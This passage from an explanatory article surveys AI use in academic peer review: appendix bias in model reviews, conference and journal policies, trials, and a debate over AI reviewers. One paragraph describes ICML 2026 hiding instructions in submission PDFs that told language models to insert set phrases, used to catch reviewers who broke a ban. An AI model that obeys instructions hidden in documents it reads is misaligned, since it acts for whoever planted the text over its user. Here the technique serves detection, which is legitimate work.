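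Two details weaken the case that language models caused the changes. To find AI-assisted reviews, Wu, Zhang and colleagues first excluded every review that contained none of the words typical of language models. A long review is more likely to contain at least one such word by chance, so this method could make AI-assisted reviews look longer. They also attribute a peak in comments on clarity and soundness around ICLR 2023 to the early spread of language models, but ICLR released those reviews on 5 November 2022, more than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

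In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had four current models review papers with long appendices and traced each criticism to its place in the paper. On ICLR 2027 submissions, 62% of the models' criticisms relied at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% of criticisms in human reviews from ICLR 2021–2024. For GPT-5, released in 2025, the share was below 30%.

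In the reviews that people submitted to ICLR, the share of criticisms drawn from appendices was 6% for the 2025 conference, 11% for 2026 and 28% for 2027. Reviewers wrote the 2027 reviews after GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out. If unassisted reviewers still drew 8.4% of their criticisms from appendices and AI drew 62%, about a third of the criticisms in the 2027 reviews would have to come from AI. This estimate is rough because other habits may also have changed.

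Ghosh and colleagues call the pattern a bias, since authors put secondary material in appendices. But some of it may reflect careful reviewing, such as comparing a headline claim with details in the appendix. In their data, only 14% of the models' criticisms rested on the appendix alone, against 4% for humans, so most of the others combined it with the main text. However, the models hardly ever criticised the opening pages, where a paper explains why its problem matters, and many of their appendix criticisms asked for more experiments or statistical checks on minor results.

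### What conferences allow

Between 1 and 27 May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 111 venues:

| Rule | 63 AI and language-processing conferences | 48 medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI use allowed | 32 | 18 |
| AI use prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Official AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |

The conferences that allow reviewers some use of AI mainly permit help with language. Most of the medical journals that also allow some use forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript, which rules out asking a model to assess it.

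At least two more conferences have since officially tried using AI in peer review. EMNLP 2026, a language-processing conference, shows AI reviews only to authors, after the rebuttal period, and then asks the authors how accurate the reviews were. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with any language model it hasn't approved, but in 2026 it ran an experiment with its own built-in model. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, Google's Paper Assistant Tool also gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers, each within about half an hour.

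Rules about reviewers' private use of language models are hard to enforce. ICML 2026 had two rules: one banned language models, and a looser one allowed them only for understanding papers and polishing text. To catch violations of the ban, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF that told a language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. They caught 398 reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their submissions. The hidden instructions flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, but in an anonymous survey 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Of those under the looser rule, 36.5% reported a use that it forbade.

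ICML also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two rules at random, and Dudík and colleagues found almost no difference in the outcomes. Choosing one rule over the other would therefore have changed few decisions, but this doesn't mean AI use is harmless, because the ban changed behaviour only modestly. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser rule.

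Allowing for chance, the two groups' scores for the same papers differed by at most about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. If the whole effect came from the 13% of reviews whose classification changed, AI use could still have raised or lowered each of those scores by about half a point.

### The dispute over policy

Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences should not use today's AI systems to write reviews. Their main reason is that human errors partly cancel out when an area chair combines several reviews, while models trained on similar data tend to err in the same direction. Suppose each of *k* reviewers gives a score whose error has variance σ² (a measure of its typical size), and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of the average is then

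$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big]$$

Averaging four reviewers' scores reduces the error variance to 25% of a single reviewer's if their errors are independent, but only to 62.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Correlated errors are therefore a strong argument against a panel of AI reviewers. They are a weaker argument against adding one AI review to several human ones, as AAAI did, because the AI's errors may differ from the human reviewers' errors.

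The other main reason Baumann and colleagues give is that authors can raise AI scores by having a model rewrite a paper. Leaving out scores, as AAAI did, removes the most direct reward for this, although authors could still learn to word papers so that they attract fewer criticisms. Baumann and colleagues also want conferences to publish their prompts so that outsiders can check for bias, whereas AAAI kept its prompts secret to make the system harder to manipulate. Both aims are reasonable, and a conference may have to compromise, for example by letting independent researchers test the system privately.

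In *Position*, Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026) argue that machine learning has to build AI assistance for peer review because the number of submissions is growing faster than the supply of qualified reviewers. They propose tools that check a reviewer's claims against the literature, help authors before submission, and show area chairs which objections remain unanswered, without replacing human judgement. In their view, the main obstacle is a lack of data on how people reach their judgements. For instance, OpenReview shows that a score rose from 5 to 6, but often not which sentence of the rebuttal persuaded the reviewer.

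Such records would supply the reasoning that DeepReview's developers had to generate artificially, but reviewers would have to write them. Wei and colleagues themselves found that most ICLR reviewers from 2019 to 2025 never replied to the authors' rebuttal, so asking reviewers to explain every change of score may produce little usable data.

In *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) propose using AI only to coach reviewers. New reviewers would first learn to recognise good and bad reviews, then fix flawed drafts, and finally review a whole paper for practice, with a language model commenting at each stage. During real reviewing, the model would point out vague, unfair or mistaken passages in a draft, and the reviewer would decide whether to change them. They accept that reviewers might come to depend on the advice, but expect that training reviewers and keeping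 revisions optional will limit this.

The ICLR 2025 trial supports part of this proposal, since many reviewers made vague comments more specific. Coaching would be harder when a reviewer has misread the paper, because the model has to understand the paper better than the reviewer did to point out the mistake. Coaching is therefore still open to the errors that make AI-written reviews risky. The reviewer may catch them, but inexperienced reviewers, who need the advice most, are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

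None of the three positions would let AI make the decisions. They differ mainly on whether AI should raise its own criticisms during reviewing. NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to compare unassisted reviewing with two kinds of help from a language model, one open-ended and one with structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked. They may partly reward length, since at ICML 2026 longer reviews tended to get higher ratings from area chairs, and adjusting for length halved the small advantage of papers reviewed under the looser rule. The experiment can't settle much of the dispute unless experts also check whether the criticisms are correct.
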